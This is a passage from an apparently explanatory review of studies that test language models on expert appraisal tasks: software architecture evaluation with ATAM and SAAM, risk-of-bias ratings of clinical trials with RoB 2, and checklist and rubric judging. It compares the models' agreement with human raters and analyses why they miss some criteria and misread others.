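A stricter comparison, using the individual scores in the thesis, counts only the findings that both raters scored at least 4. The tool had 19 such findings out of 47. The students had two out of 21, and the tool had found both of those as well. The tool clearly did better, even though one rater considered three of its 19 good findings to be the same risk in different words.

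But the students were a weak comparison group, with an hour at most and little practical experience. They also wrote in shorthand. One of their tradeoffs was just "Security vs. Scalability", which the raters scored 2 and 1. The tool wrote full sentences that explained causes and effects, and the raters often mentioned clarity in their comments. Some of the difference in scores therefore reflects writing rather than analysis. The writing style may also have revealed which of the anonymized findings came from the tool.

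The tool did much better on the single application than on the microservices design. Both raters gave at least a 4 to eight of the ten risks it listed for the application, but to only one of the seven it listed for microservices. One of the rejected risks was that building authentication into every microservice would add overhead. That is a reasonable warning about microservices in general, but in the design the model was given, a single user service handled all authentication, so both raters gave the risk a 1.

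### Two raters who rarely agreed

Le Dac also calculated Cohen's kappa for the raters' scores of the tool's findings. It was 0.23 for risks, -0.04 for sensitivity points and -0.13 for tradeoffs. For the last two, the raters gave identical scores slightly less often than they would have by chance.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because plain kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, and near misses are common on a five-point scale. Quadratically weighted kappa, calculated from the scores in the thesis, is 0.59 for risks, 0.21 for sensitivity points and -0.04 for tradeoffs. So the raters broadly agreed on which risks mattered but had no common view of which tradeoffs did. The figure for risks is imprecise because there were only 17 of them.

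The raters also had very different backgrounds. One had carried out several architecture evaluations and knew ATAM, while the other told Le Dac that he considered himself a novice in software architecture. They disagreed about replication lag, the delay before copies of a database catch up with the original. The experienced rater gave this risk a 5 because it can lead to outdated data and slow responses. The novice gave it a 1 because he saw it as a configuration issue rather than an architectural one. This was not necessarily a beginner's mistake, since experts also disagree about where architecture ends and operations begin.

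The results are less favorable to the tool when only the experienced rater's scores are counted. That rater scored the students' risks slightly higher on average than the tool's (4.0 against 3.8), but still scored the tool's sensitivity points and tradeoffs clearly higher.

### A simulated evaluation team

In the studies by Capilla and colleagues and by Le Dac, the models worked from supplied scenarios. Kakran and colleagues also had a model write the scenarios, in the most complete attempt so far to automate ATAM. In work submitted in July 2026, they tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.2, none of which is among the strongest models of December 2026.

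The four roles that the model plays (customer, manager, architect and evaluation team) never talk to each other directly. They read and write a shared record, a structured file with a fixed place for each kind of information. On each turn, the model receives the instructions for its role, the current record and a short memory of the last three actions. An ATAM run goes like this:

1. The architect role reads the description of the system and looks for gaps. If the text mentions a database but not how heavily people use it, the architect can write a question in the record. The customer role looks for the answer in the description and writes it down. The architect then lists the main design approaches and the qualities that each one supports.
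2. The manager role turns the business goals into rated scenarios for the utility tree, which the architect checks and can send back.
3. The manager adds more scenarios to widen the coverage, including everyday uses, future growth and extreme situations.
4. The evaluation team role reads the whole record, asks the architect for estimates if necessary, and writes down the risks, non-risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points.

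The instructions tell the architect to be defensive and the evaluation team to be sceptical, so that the roles don't simply agree with each other. The model also writes a short explanation with every entry, which helped the researchers tell sound conclusions from invented ones.

The four-role setup follows the order of ATAM quite closely, and the shared record lets a reader trace a risk back to its scenario. Kakran and colleagues did not give the same models the same descriptions with one plain prompt, so it is unknown whether the four roles improve the findings. If the same model plays both the sceptical evaluator and the defensive architect, it may also overlook the same things in both roles.

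The SAAM version works similarly but concentrates on changes to the system. The architect role sorts the scenarios into those the design already supports and those that would require modifying it. For the second group, it estimates the effort and identifies the components involved. If several unrelated changes affect the same component, that component may contain too much unrelated functionality.

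The researchers collected 18 ATAM and 21 SAAM reviews from 334 search results, discarding those that did not describe both the architecture and the findings in enough detail. A language model copied the information from each paper into a template, and two of the researchers checked it against the original. In seven of the 39 cases the model had left out scenarios, and in two it had invented minor details to fill gaps. The researchers corrected these errors before the test. Anyone using such a system at work would have to do the same checking or accept that some reviews will start from a faulty description.

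The most expensive runs, with Claude, cost about $0.40 each, while Kakran and colleagues estimate that a human ATAM evaluation costs $5,000 to $10,000. They report that a run takes under five minutes, which is true of the ATAM runs, but Claude's SAAM runs took six and a half minutes on average. A more important caveat is that the human price includes meetings in which stakeholders explain what they need, and the $0.40 doesn't cover any substitute for them.

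### What the scores of 4.5 and 3.9 mean

Kakran and colleagues report in their abstract that the system achieved 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness. Both are average human ratings, but no single model achieved both. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.5 for relevance on ATAM, but only about 3.5 for completeness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.9 for completeness on SAAM. The table shows the human scores alongside those of the LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

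| Method and model | Relevance (judge / people) | Completeness (judge / people) | Conciseness (judge / people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 / 4.38 | 3.18 / 3.71 | 4.19 / 4.54 |
| SAAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.89 / 4.29 | 3.24 / 3.75 | 4.10 / 4.29 |
| SAAM, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.47 / 3.92 | 4.23 / 3.88 | 3.89 / 2.96 |
| ATAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.44 / 4.55 | 3.58 / 3.45 | 4.88 / 4.36 |
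| ATAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.25 / 4.14 | 3.31 / 3.18 | 4.43 / 3.86 |
| ATAM, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.64 / 4.18 | 4.25 / 3.64 | 4.14 / 3.18 |

The LLM judge ranked Claude first for relevance on SAAM, while the human raters ranked it last. Claude wrote by far the longest reports, and Kakran and colleagues suspect that the judge favoured long answers. The human raters, by contrast, gave Claude less than 3 for conciseness on SAAM.

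The human scores have problems too. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had built the system and knew what they hoped to find. They worked independently, but the paper gives no figure for how closely they agreed. They also seem to have rated only some of the reports. The printed averages fit 22 ratings per model for ATAM and 24 for SAAM, whereas two people rating every report would have produced 36 and 42. With so few ratings, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between models could easily be due to chance.

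"Relevance" also has a narrow meaning here. A finding is relevant if it is specifically about the architecture under review, so a report can score highly on relevance even if most of its risks are unimportant. The raters saw roughly this pattern, and marked the reports down on conciseness for listing low-impact risks next to critical ones. Kakran and colleagues write that the models often put minor details, such as mismatched software dependencies, ahead of structural problems.

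Completeness is closer to a detection rate, since it measures how fully the model identified the critical risks and sensitivity points in the human report. But the raters gave 3.5 out of 5 as an overall impression and didn't match the findings one by one, so it's unclear whether the model found half of the published risks or nearly all of them.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, as may have happened with ChatGPT in the test by Rose and colleagues. Some of the reviews, like the one of Wargame 2000, have been public for more than two decades. The researchers kept the findings out of the starting information, but this doesn't help if a model was trained on the original paper. The models' reports shared few exact words with the human ones, so the models were probably not repeating memorized text. However, a model can reproduce a finding from its training data, such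 as a problem with a system's radio link, without reproducing the original wording.

The clean inputs probably helped as well. According to Kakran and colleagues, the ATAM reports were much better when the starting information included candidate scenarios that stakeholders had already proposed. When a SAAM description was sparse, the models often fell back on generic requirements.

### Thin documents and informal diagrams

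*Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026) shows the effect of poor documentation more clearly, although its test did not use ATAM. The researchers asked two older open-weight models, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, to score the documentation of two software projects on 25 statements, such as whether the key design decisions "are presented and justified". Two software architects scored the same statements from 0 (disagree completely) to 4 (agree completely).

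The models' scores differed from the architects' by an average of 27 percent for the well-documented project and 43 percent for the one with thin documentation. If these are percentages of the full scale, 43 percent is no better than guessing, since two sets of random scores would differ by 40 percent on average. The models were also much less consistent on the thinly documented project when the researchers repeated the test. Documentation may not be the only cause of these differences, since the study covered only two projects. The models read each file separately, after a keyword filter had removed files that seemed irrelevant, so they could have missed information spread across several files.

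The tool didn't save much time either. It took 68 minutes on the larger project, compared with 60 for the people, and 14 minutes on the smaller one, compared with 22. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware and have since moved to newer models from a cloud provider, so these times are out of date.

De Oliveira and Mendonça (2025), in *LLM-based Quality Assessment of Software Architecture Diagrams*, asked ChatGPT-4o to assess diagrams from four open-source projects for clarity, consistency, completeness, accuracy and level of detail. The model gave useful feedback and noticed inconsistencies, often in line with the experts, but it sometimes treated a deliberate omission as a mistake. An architect drawing how orders flow through a shop may leave out the monitoring system because it isn't relevant, and a model that sees only the diagram and a short description can't easily tell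 that the omission was deliberate.

A larger test with newer models produced similar results. In *How Reliable Are LLM Evaluations of Microservice Architecture Diagrams?*, Cerqueira had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluate diagrams of six real systems. Cerqueira divided the five criteria into 15 specific checks, such as whether the diagram shows the relevant external users and systems, instead of asking for a general verdict on each criterion. The models and two software engineers per diagram scored each check from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

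Weighted kappa between the models and the engineers was 0.31. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.76 for telling satisfactory items (3 or 4) from unsatisfactory ones (1 or 2). F1 combines two shares: the models passed 80 percent of the items that the engineers considered satisfactory, and 73 percent of the items that the models passed were satisfactory. But F1 doesn't count the unsatisfactory items that the models correctly identified, and finding those is the point of a review. A reviewer who passed everything would also get an F1 of 0.76 if 61 percent of the items were satisfactory. The 73 percent figure is more useful to an architect, because it means that the engineers had found fault with about one in four of the items that the models passed.

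These diagrams were public, so the models may have already seen them or discussions of them. The engineers' scores are also an imperfect reference, because the researchers decided when the two engineers disagreed about whether a result was satisfactory. Cerqueira recommends using the models for a first pass that shows people where to look more closely, not for final verdicts.

### Drafting a review and judging a design

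Kakran and colleagues make a similar case for their own system, which they present as a tool for architects, not a replacement for an evaluation team. An architect would give it the available documents and get back a draft with scenarios and risks. They would then delete whatever doesn't matter to the business, change the priorities and write the recommendations, which depend on budgets and on what the developers can do. Many organisations never carry out a formal review because it takes too much time and money, so their alternative to a flawed draft is often no review.

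Part of this argument is well supported, because the models did produce usable material cheaply. Even Llama 3 70B produced far more findings that Le Dac's raters considered relevant than the students did. Copilot described sensitivity points more precisely than the students in the Spanish course, and Claude raised a concern about Wargame 2000 that was not in the human review. A draft that is half wrong can still be valuable if the reader can identify the errors.

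Separating the weak findings from the sound ones takes time, and none of these researchers measured how much. Le Dac's tool took about 21 minutes to produce its 47 findings, while the students took about 103 minutes to produce their 21. If an architect spent two minutes checking each of the tool's findings, the review would take about 115 minutes in total. The architect would have a better list than the students' but would not have saved any time. An experienced architect might reject the weak findings in seconds, which would preserve most of the time saved. To find out, researchers would have to give some architects a model's draft and have others start from nothing, then compare the time taken and the quality of the finished reviews.

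The evidence that models can judge a design is much weaker. In all three ATAM studies, the models listed many risks but were poor at separating the important ones from the less important ones, or from warnings that did not fit the design. This weakness is serious for ATAM reviews because a team usually has more scenarios than it can analyse and needs help choosing among them more than it needs new ones.

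Better prompts may solve some of this. Capilla and colleagues think examples and more information about the system would have helped Copilot identify fewer but more critical risks. Kakran and colleagues suggest giving the model stricter business guidelines and explicit project constraints. *CAPRA* (2026), which describes a system for giving feedback on software architecture documents, recommends splitting the evaluation into narrow checks and tying each judgement to concrete evidence. Requiring evidence might have stopped Le Dac's tool from warning about authentication in every microservice, since nothing in the design supported those warnings.

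It would not have given the tool any information about how much a failed login costs the shop. Stronger models than those tested may well be better at identifying the risks that follow from a particular design. But if nobody has written down what the business can tolerate, both a model and an expert who had only the documents would have to guess how important a risk is.

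## Do models do better at appraising clinical trials, where more tests exist?

Models have usually shown only modest agreement with experts when applying RoB 2, Cochrane's current risk-of-bias tool, even though appraising a clinical trial doesn't require a manager to explain what the business can tolerate. Experts often disagree with one another about RoB 2 ratings too, as they do about RoB 1 ratings.

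### How RoB 2 turns answers into a rating

An assessor using RoB 2 rates one result of a trial, such as a drug's effect on pain after six weeks. The same trial may get a different rating for another result, such as the number of deaths. The rating depends on five domains, each covering one way in which bias can arise:

1. Randomisation: whether chance alone decided who got which treatment.
2. Deviations from the intended treatment: whether patients or staff departed from the plan, and whether the analysis dealt with this properly.
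3. Missing data: whether the patients with no recorded outcome could have changed the result.
4. Measurement: whether knowing who got which treatment could have influenced the measurements.
5. Selective reporting: whether the researchers chose the reported figure from several because it looked good.

*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists the 22 signalling questions that an assessor works through across these domains. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. Some questions apply only after particular answers to earlier ones. A flowchart for each domain then turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

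The randomisation domain has three questions. Was the order of treatments random? Did it stay secret until each patient had joined the trial? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation? Secrecy matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug might save that place for someone healthier. If the order was random and secret and the groups look similar, the domain is at low risk of bias. If the doctors could find out the next treatment in advance, it is at high risk. If the report doesn't mention secrecy but the groups look similar, the rating is "some concerns".

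As with RoB 1, the overall risk of bias is low only if every domain is rated low, and high if any domain is rated high. It can also be high if several domains are rated "some concerns" and the assessor thinks that together they substantially lower confidence in the result.

A reporting checklist requires less judgement than RoB 2, because the assessor mainly has to check whether the report mentions something. With RoB 2, the assessor also has to decide what an omission means. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cochrane team assessing a trial report that did not mention whether the allocation order was kept secret. The team assumed that it was, because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the trial and had probably cut the details to save words. Two assessors can therefore read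 the same report correctly and still rate it differently. One who reasons as the team did answers "probably yes" and may rate the risk of bias as low, while one who answers "no information" ends up with "some concerns".

Other questions are even harder to answer from the text alone. If patients dropped out of a depression trial, the assessor has to judge how likely they are to have left because they were getting worse. Even the researchers who ran the trial often don't know. Huang and colleagues' three reviewers needed about half an hour per trial.

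### Fifty trials with three sets of ratings

The most informative test is *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026), because it includes every rating. The researchers randomly selected 50 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) that had used RoB 2, and took one trial from each. They compared the ratings published by the original reviewers, those of a panel of three of the study's authors, and those of ChatGPT-o3. Without seeing the published ratings, the panel members each rated the trials alone, then settled their differences by discussion or with the help of a fourth author. ChatGPT-o3 rated the trials in April and May 2025, using the full article, a detailed prompt built from the official guidance, and a new chat for each trial.

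| Who is compared | Same overall rating | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members with one another | 70% | 0.56 |
| Original reviewers with the panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| Model with the panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| Model with the original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 |

The model agreed with the panel less than the original reviewers did, but with 50 trials the difference is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.00 to 0.43 for the model and 0.15 to 0.55 for the original reviewers. The panel members agreed more with one another, partly because they worked as a team, whereas the original reviewers came from 50 separate projects.

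The model agreed least with the original reviewers, which also suggests that it wasn't just repeating their published ratings from its training data.

Counting the individual ratings shows where the model and the panel differed:

| Panel's rating | Model: low | Model: some concerns | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Some concerns | 3 | 11 | 10 | 24 |
| High | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
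| Total | 12 | 21 | 17 | 50 |

### A severe assessor can still miss most problems

The model rated 17 trials (34 percent) high-risk, compared with 22 percent for the panel and 12 percent for the original reviewers. Even with so many high ratings, it caught only five of the 11 trials the panel rated high-risk. Picking 17 trials at random would have caught three or four on average. The original reviewers also caught five, but they rated only six trials high-risk.

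Treating "some concerns" as a warning too would not help much. The model would then flag 38 of the 50 trials and catch nine of the 11, but a random choice of 38 would catch about eight.

The model and the panel rated different aspects of the trials severely. Of the model's 12 high ratings that the panel did not share, 11 involved randomisation or missing data. For randomisation, the panel usually had some concerns too but considered them less serious.

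The six trials that the model missed fall into two groups. In three, the panel found one serious problem. In two of these, the problem was missing data, and the model rated all five domains low risk. In the third, it was randomisation, which the model rated "some concerns". In the other three trials, the panel rated no domain high risk, but it rated three or four domains "some concerns" and judged them serious in combination. The model gave that rating to only one or two domains in each of these trials.

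Gandhi and colleagues think their prompt made the model too strict. It told the model to rely only on reported information and not to speculate, while the panel also looked up the trials in public registries. The model could search the web, but the researchers had no record of whether it did. The strict instruction may well explain some of the additional high ratings, since a model that isn't allowed to speculate has to treat missing information as a problem. But it can't easily explain why the model overlooked problems that the panel found.

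Missing registry information probably wasn't the main cause either. Registries matter most for judging selective reporting, because they show what the researchers had planned, and that was one of the domains where the model agreed best with the panel.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested this explanation more directly. They gave four models 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals, along with the trial protocols where available. For trials without a protocol, they replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the published one and recalculated the overall rating. ChatGPT o3's kappa hardly changed, going from 0.06 to 0.05.

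In that study, carried out between March and May 2025, ChatGPT o3 rated 29 trials as high risk, based on the published percentages, but these included only 11 of the 20 that the reviewers had rated high. Gemini Flash 2.0 rated only two trials high, and one of them was among the 20. Anyone choosing by kappa alone would still have picked Gemini, because its kappa of 0.13 was the highest of the four models.

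Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model could help reviewers by setting aside trials that are clearly at low risk. In their own data, the model rated 12 trials low risk, but the panel had rated two of those high risk. Reviewers who set aside all 12 would have overlooked two of the 11 trials that most needed their attention.

### Good answers and wrong ratings

A model can answer the signalling questions well and still give the wrong rating. Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials, finishing in August 2024. Half of the trials were used to assess the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they stuck to it, and the other half to assess the effect of following the treatment. RoB 2 has different questions on deviations from treatment for these two cases.

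The model gave the same answers as the three reviewers to 83 percent of the signalling questions. But its overall rating matched theirs for only 65 percent of the trials about the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70 percent of those about the effect of following it. One reason was that the model sometimes rated a domain by impression instead of applying the flowchart, often choosing "some concerns" even when its answers led to a different rating.

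The researchers then put the model's answers into a spreadsheet that applied the official rules. For the trials about following the treatment, the match rose from 55 to 95 percent on deviations and from 70 to 90 percent on the overall rating. For the trials about assignment, the overall match stayed at 65 percent, because applying the rules correctly doesn't fix wrong answers. The spreadsheet step is easy to copy, and Chintalapati and colleagues' system also leaves the flowcharts to ordinary software.

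Even the 90 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated all 20 of the trials about following the treatment "high", so always answering "high" would have scored 100 percent. They had rated 15 of the 20 trials about assignment "some concerns", so always giving that answer would have scored 75 percent, ten points more than the model.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) reports higher agreement for an older model, o3-mini-high. The model assessed 29 trials twice between December 2024 and February 2025, and its overall ratings matched those of Cochrane reviewers for 79 percent of trials in one run and 86 percent in the other. However, the study counted "some concerns" and "high" as the same rating. Doing the same with Gandhi and colleagues' data raises the agreement between ChatGPT-o3 and the panel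 from 46 to 74 percent.

Even so, over Lai and colleagues' two runs, the model only once gave a low-risk overall rating to a trial that the reviewers had concerns about, and it raised nine false alarms. It was much less thorough within individual domains. Averaged across them, it found 61 percent of the reviewers' concerns in one run and 53 percent in the other. Many of these misses don't affect the overall rating, because one flagged domain is enough to flag a trial. The model may therefore be good enough for choosing which trials to read closely, but not for finding out what is wrong with them.

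Lai and colleagues also examined the 74 domain ratings on which the model and the reviewers disagreed. In 19 cases, the two had taken different information from the report. In the other 55, they had found the same information but judged it differently, so most of the difficulty was in the judgment that RoB 2 requires. For example, the model tended to raise concerns when a report did not use the words "allocation concealment" (keeping the order of treatments secret), while the reviewers accepted "centralized randomization" as a sign that the order had been secret.

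The most favourable RoB 2 result comes from *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, in which ChatGPT-4o, tested in January 2025, identified 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated at high risk of bias (78 percent). The reviewers agreed with 53 percent of the model's 40 high ratings, a figure the article wrongly reports as the detection rate. The result may not carry over to other topics, since 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. Patients in exercise trials usually know which treatment they are getting, so the same few problems probably recurred across these trials.

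### How much the experts disagree

Human agreement on RoB 2 varies widely. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by Minozzi and colleagues. In one, four people rated 70 trials on unrelated topics, and kappa for the overall rating was only 0.16. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) notes that these raters were experienced and that their kappas for the separate domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Agreement was lowest on deviations from the intended treatment, which was also ChatGPT-o3's worst domain in Gandhi and colleagues' test, with a kappa of 0.03 against the panel.

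In the other study, four people rated trials on one topic. In a practice round their kappa was -0.15, slightly worse than chance. After they wrote down how to apply RoB 2 to that topic, it rose to 0.42. The general guidance evidently leaves many questions open, such as how many missing patients are too many, and people agree much better once they have settled them together.

Chintalapati and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Two experts independently answered the signalling questions for 20 trials of treatments for children, and their kappa was 0.40. This may slightly overstate their agreement, since both worked in a program that showed them a model's suggested answers. One expert was consistently more cautious than the other. They reached full agreement after meeting to discuss their differences and reread the guidance.

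A competent reviewer who had never discussed the conventions with the original team might therefore agree with the published ratings no better than a model does, so a kappa of about 0.2 doesn't show that the model is worse than such a reviewer. Gandhi and colleagues' trial-by-trial ratings are stronger evidence against the model. The panel, which had never worked with the original reviewers, agreed with five of their six high ratings but with only five of the model's 17. A high rating from the original reviewers was thus a much better sign of a problem than one from the model.

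This comparison still assumes the panel was right. Its members gave the same overall rating only 70 percent of the time before they discussed their differences, so some of the 12 high ratings that only the model gave may have been justified. Someone would have to reread those trials to find out.

### Higher scores with simpler tools

Models have scored better with simpler tools. One of the first studies, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), used a modified version of RoB 1 and reported accuracy above 84.5 percent for two models on 30 trials. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues call these results surprising and note that the trials covered only three topics and that the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, low and high.

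Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*. Cohort studies follow groups of people over time without assigning them to treatments. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-128k and DeepSeek-V3 apply eight criteria to 30 of these studies, and accuracy was 81 to 83 percent. The criteria came with detailed instructions, and the researchers reduced the four possible answers to low or high risk. The models did not have to combine their answers into an overall rating.

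The way Xia and colleagues established the reference judgements may also have helped the models. Three experts first rated the studies, then compared the models' ratings with Cochrane's. Where these differed, the experts reread and discussed the studies before giving their final answers. Seeing a model's rating could have made them more likely to agree with it.

Here too, a model with high average accuracy can miss many problems. ChatGPT-4o had the highest average, 83 percent, but caught only 55 percent of the problems with how researchers had selected participants. Moonshot caught 92 percent of those problems, with a slightly lower average accuracy.

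A simpler tool doesn't guarantee a good score, however. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on more than 4,000 published RoB 1 judgements and tested it on 161 judgements about trials published in 2025. It matched the experts on 73 to 74 percent, while always answering "low" would have matched 68 percent. The two experts, who had agreed on their criteria beforehand, gave the same rating in 149 of the 161 cases (93 percent), well above the model's rate of agreement with them.

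Of these researchers, only Nyrhi and colleagues used both Cochrane tools with the same models. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2. This is consistent with RoB 2 being harder, but the two sets of trials differed, so the tool may not be the only reason for the lower kappa.

### Why the results differ so much

The published kappas are not all weighted the same way. The 0.51 in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* corresponds to quadratic weights, while Gandhi and colleagues used linear weights and Nyrhi and colleagues used none. With linear weights, the 0.51 becomes 0.40, compared with 0.23 for Gandhi and colleagues. Without weights, the two values are 0.33 and 0.17.

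The effects of the other differences are easiest to see where researchers changed one thing and kept the rest largely the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three rating categories or two | ChatGPT-o3's ratings of 50 trials (Gandhi and colleagues) | 46% or 74% agreement with the panel |
| Cochrane's ratings or a new panel's as the reference | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of 40 trials (Huang and colleagues) | 65% or 74% average accuracy on the domains |
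| One passage from the report or the full text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the signalling questions (Chintalapati and colleagues) | Average score of 0.73 or 0.82 out of 1 |
| Three different prompts | Claude 2 and 100 trials (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Four different models | The prompt and 100 trials (Nyrhi and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.06 to 0.13, with 5% to 55% of high-risk trials caught |

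The number of categories affected agreement most, though it is unrelated to how well a model appraises trials. It therefore helps to check what each study counted as a correct answer before comparing two studies.

The model agreed more often with Huang and colleagues' reviewers than with the Cochrane teams. The reviewers followed a single set of conventions and deliberately read only the main text of each article, as the model did, while the Cochrane teams had their own conventions and could use other documents.

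Giving the model more text helped too. In Chintalapati and colleagues' test, a search program selected passages for each question and often missed the relevant one. Rose and colleagues' model may have lost some agreement because it received only the methods sections. But missing text can't fully explain the low scores, since ChatGPT-o3 had the full articles and still agreed only modestly with the panel.

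In a study now mainly of historical interest, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested Claude 2 in February 2024. Its overall ratings matched those of Cochrane reviewers for 41 percent of trials, with a weighted kappa of 0.22. Changing the prompt made little difference, and Claude 3 Opus, tested a month later, did about as well.

That kappa is almost the same as the one between ChatGPT-o3 and Gandhi and colleagues' panel more than a year later, but the two models made opposite mistakes. Claude 2 rarely rated anything "high". It and the Cochrane reviewers rated a domain at opposite ends of the scale 18 times, and in 16 of those cases the reviewers chose "high" and Claude 2 chose "low". ChatGPT-o3 was too severe. A team that had learned to distrust Claude 2's low ratings would have had to watch for a different error after switching to ChatGPT-o3.

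All of these RoB 2 tests used models available by May 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Better reading and reasoning should reduce some of the errors, such as overlooking missing data or failing to follow a flowchart. It is less clear how much they would help with a review team's unwritten conventions.

Some reviewers already use language models to appraise trials, without waiting for new tests. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (2026), a review of randomised trials, used four AI systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make the first RoB 2 assessments. Claude Opus 4.5 then reconciled the differences before people reviewed the result. The researchers did not calculate how closely the four systems agreed. Close agreement could have meant that the systems made the same mistakes, and only a comparison with independent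 human ratings of the same trials would have helped to tell.

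## Why do models apply some criteria well and others badly?

In the RoB 2 test by Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the expert panel much more closely on selective reporting than on deviations from the intended treatment. The differences between criteria were far larger in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), in which five language models answered 21 yes-or-no questions about published studies. The models almost always agreed with the experts on some questions, but on one they agreed only about 10 percent of the time.

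Random guessing would get about half of the answers to a yes-or-no question right, so a score of 10 percent can't come from guessing or missing information. The models must have interpreted the question differently from the experts, and in the same way nearly every time.

### Twenty-one questions about a study

The checklist, called GRoLTS, covers the reporting of latent trajectory studies. These studies follow people over time and use statistics to sort them into classes whose symptoms develop in similar ways. After a traumatic event, for example, one class may recover quickly while another stays ill for years. Researchers don't know the right number of classes in advance, so they try solutions with one, two, three or more classes and choose the best. The checklist items are yes-or-no questions about whether the article reports what a reader needs to judge that work. A study's total score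 is its number of yes answers.

Van der Kuil and colleagues began with 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that experts had already rated. They tested GPT-5 mini, in its August 2025 version, and four models that they ran on their own hardware: Llama 3.3 70B, Magistral Small, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3-Next 80B. None is close to the strongest models of December 2026. The process was the same for each:

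1. A program converted the article to plain text and split it into passages of about 1,000 words, with a small overlap.
2. For each checklist question, a search program picked the ten passages closest to it in meaning.
3. The language model received one question with its ten passages. It had to write a short rationale, copy out supporting sentences word for word, and answer yes or no. The instructions told it to answer no if the information was missing or unclear.

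Ten passages contain up to 10,500 words, which is most or all of a typical article, so the search step probably caused few of the errors.

Item 15 is one criterion that the language models applied badly. It asks whether the article reports the number of people in each class "for each model", meaning for every solution the researchers tried. Suppose an article compares solutions with two to five classes, chooses the one with four, and reports that its classes contain 60, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the patients. An expert answers no, because the sizes for the other solutions are missing. The language models often found one set of figures like this and answered yes. Elsewhere the paper quotes the item with the words "for all models tested", which are harder to misread.

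Item 18, the item with 10 percent accuracy, has the same problem. It asks for plots of every solution, but the language models often said yes after finding one plot. The experts could compare it with item 17, which asks for a plot of the final solution only, and see that item 18 must require more. The language models saw each item alone, and the researchers didn't test whether showing them the neighbouring items would have helped.

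### Part of the answer taken for the whole

Stronger models make this mistake too, though less often. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 items. Each item pairs one criterion with a piece of work by an AI system, and the judge has to decide whether the work meets the criterion. The work is a research report in 1,615 items and the record of a programming task in the other 843. Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4 percent, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

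The test used 18 models, the newest from spring 2026. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria the judge recognised as met and the share of unmet criteria it recognised as unmet. Guessing gives 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on the programming records. The two human groups averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models did about as well as trained people. The people had an advantage, since the final labels came largely from their own answers.

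Peng and colleagues read through the strongest models' errors and found two main kinds. In one, the judge accepted partial evidence as full evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a particular statistical test and a point about industry diversification, but the weaker Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In the other, the judge added a requirement of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that correctly described a software filter because the report didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

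Asking a model again often doesn't help, because it tends to repeat the same misreading. On about a fifth of the programming criteria, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right, and taking a majority vote over several attempts made the wrong answer more likely.

The wording of the criteria is only part of the explanation, because some errors are specific to a model. If wording explained every error, the models would have failed on the same criteria, but the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16 percent on the reports and 21 percent on the programming records.

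RuVerBench also leaves out most of the difficult wording, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous, called for subjective preferences or combined several independent conditions. The high scores therefore show only how well models apply the remaining criteria, and a published evaluation method may contain many of the kinds that were removed.

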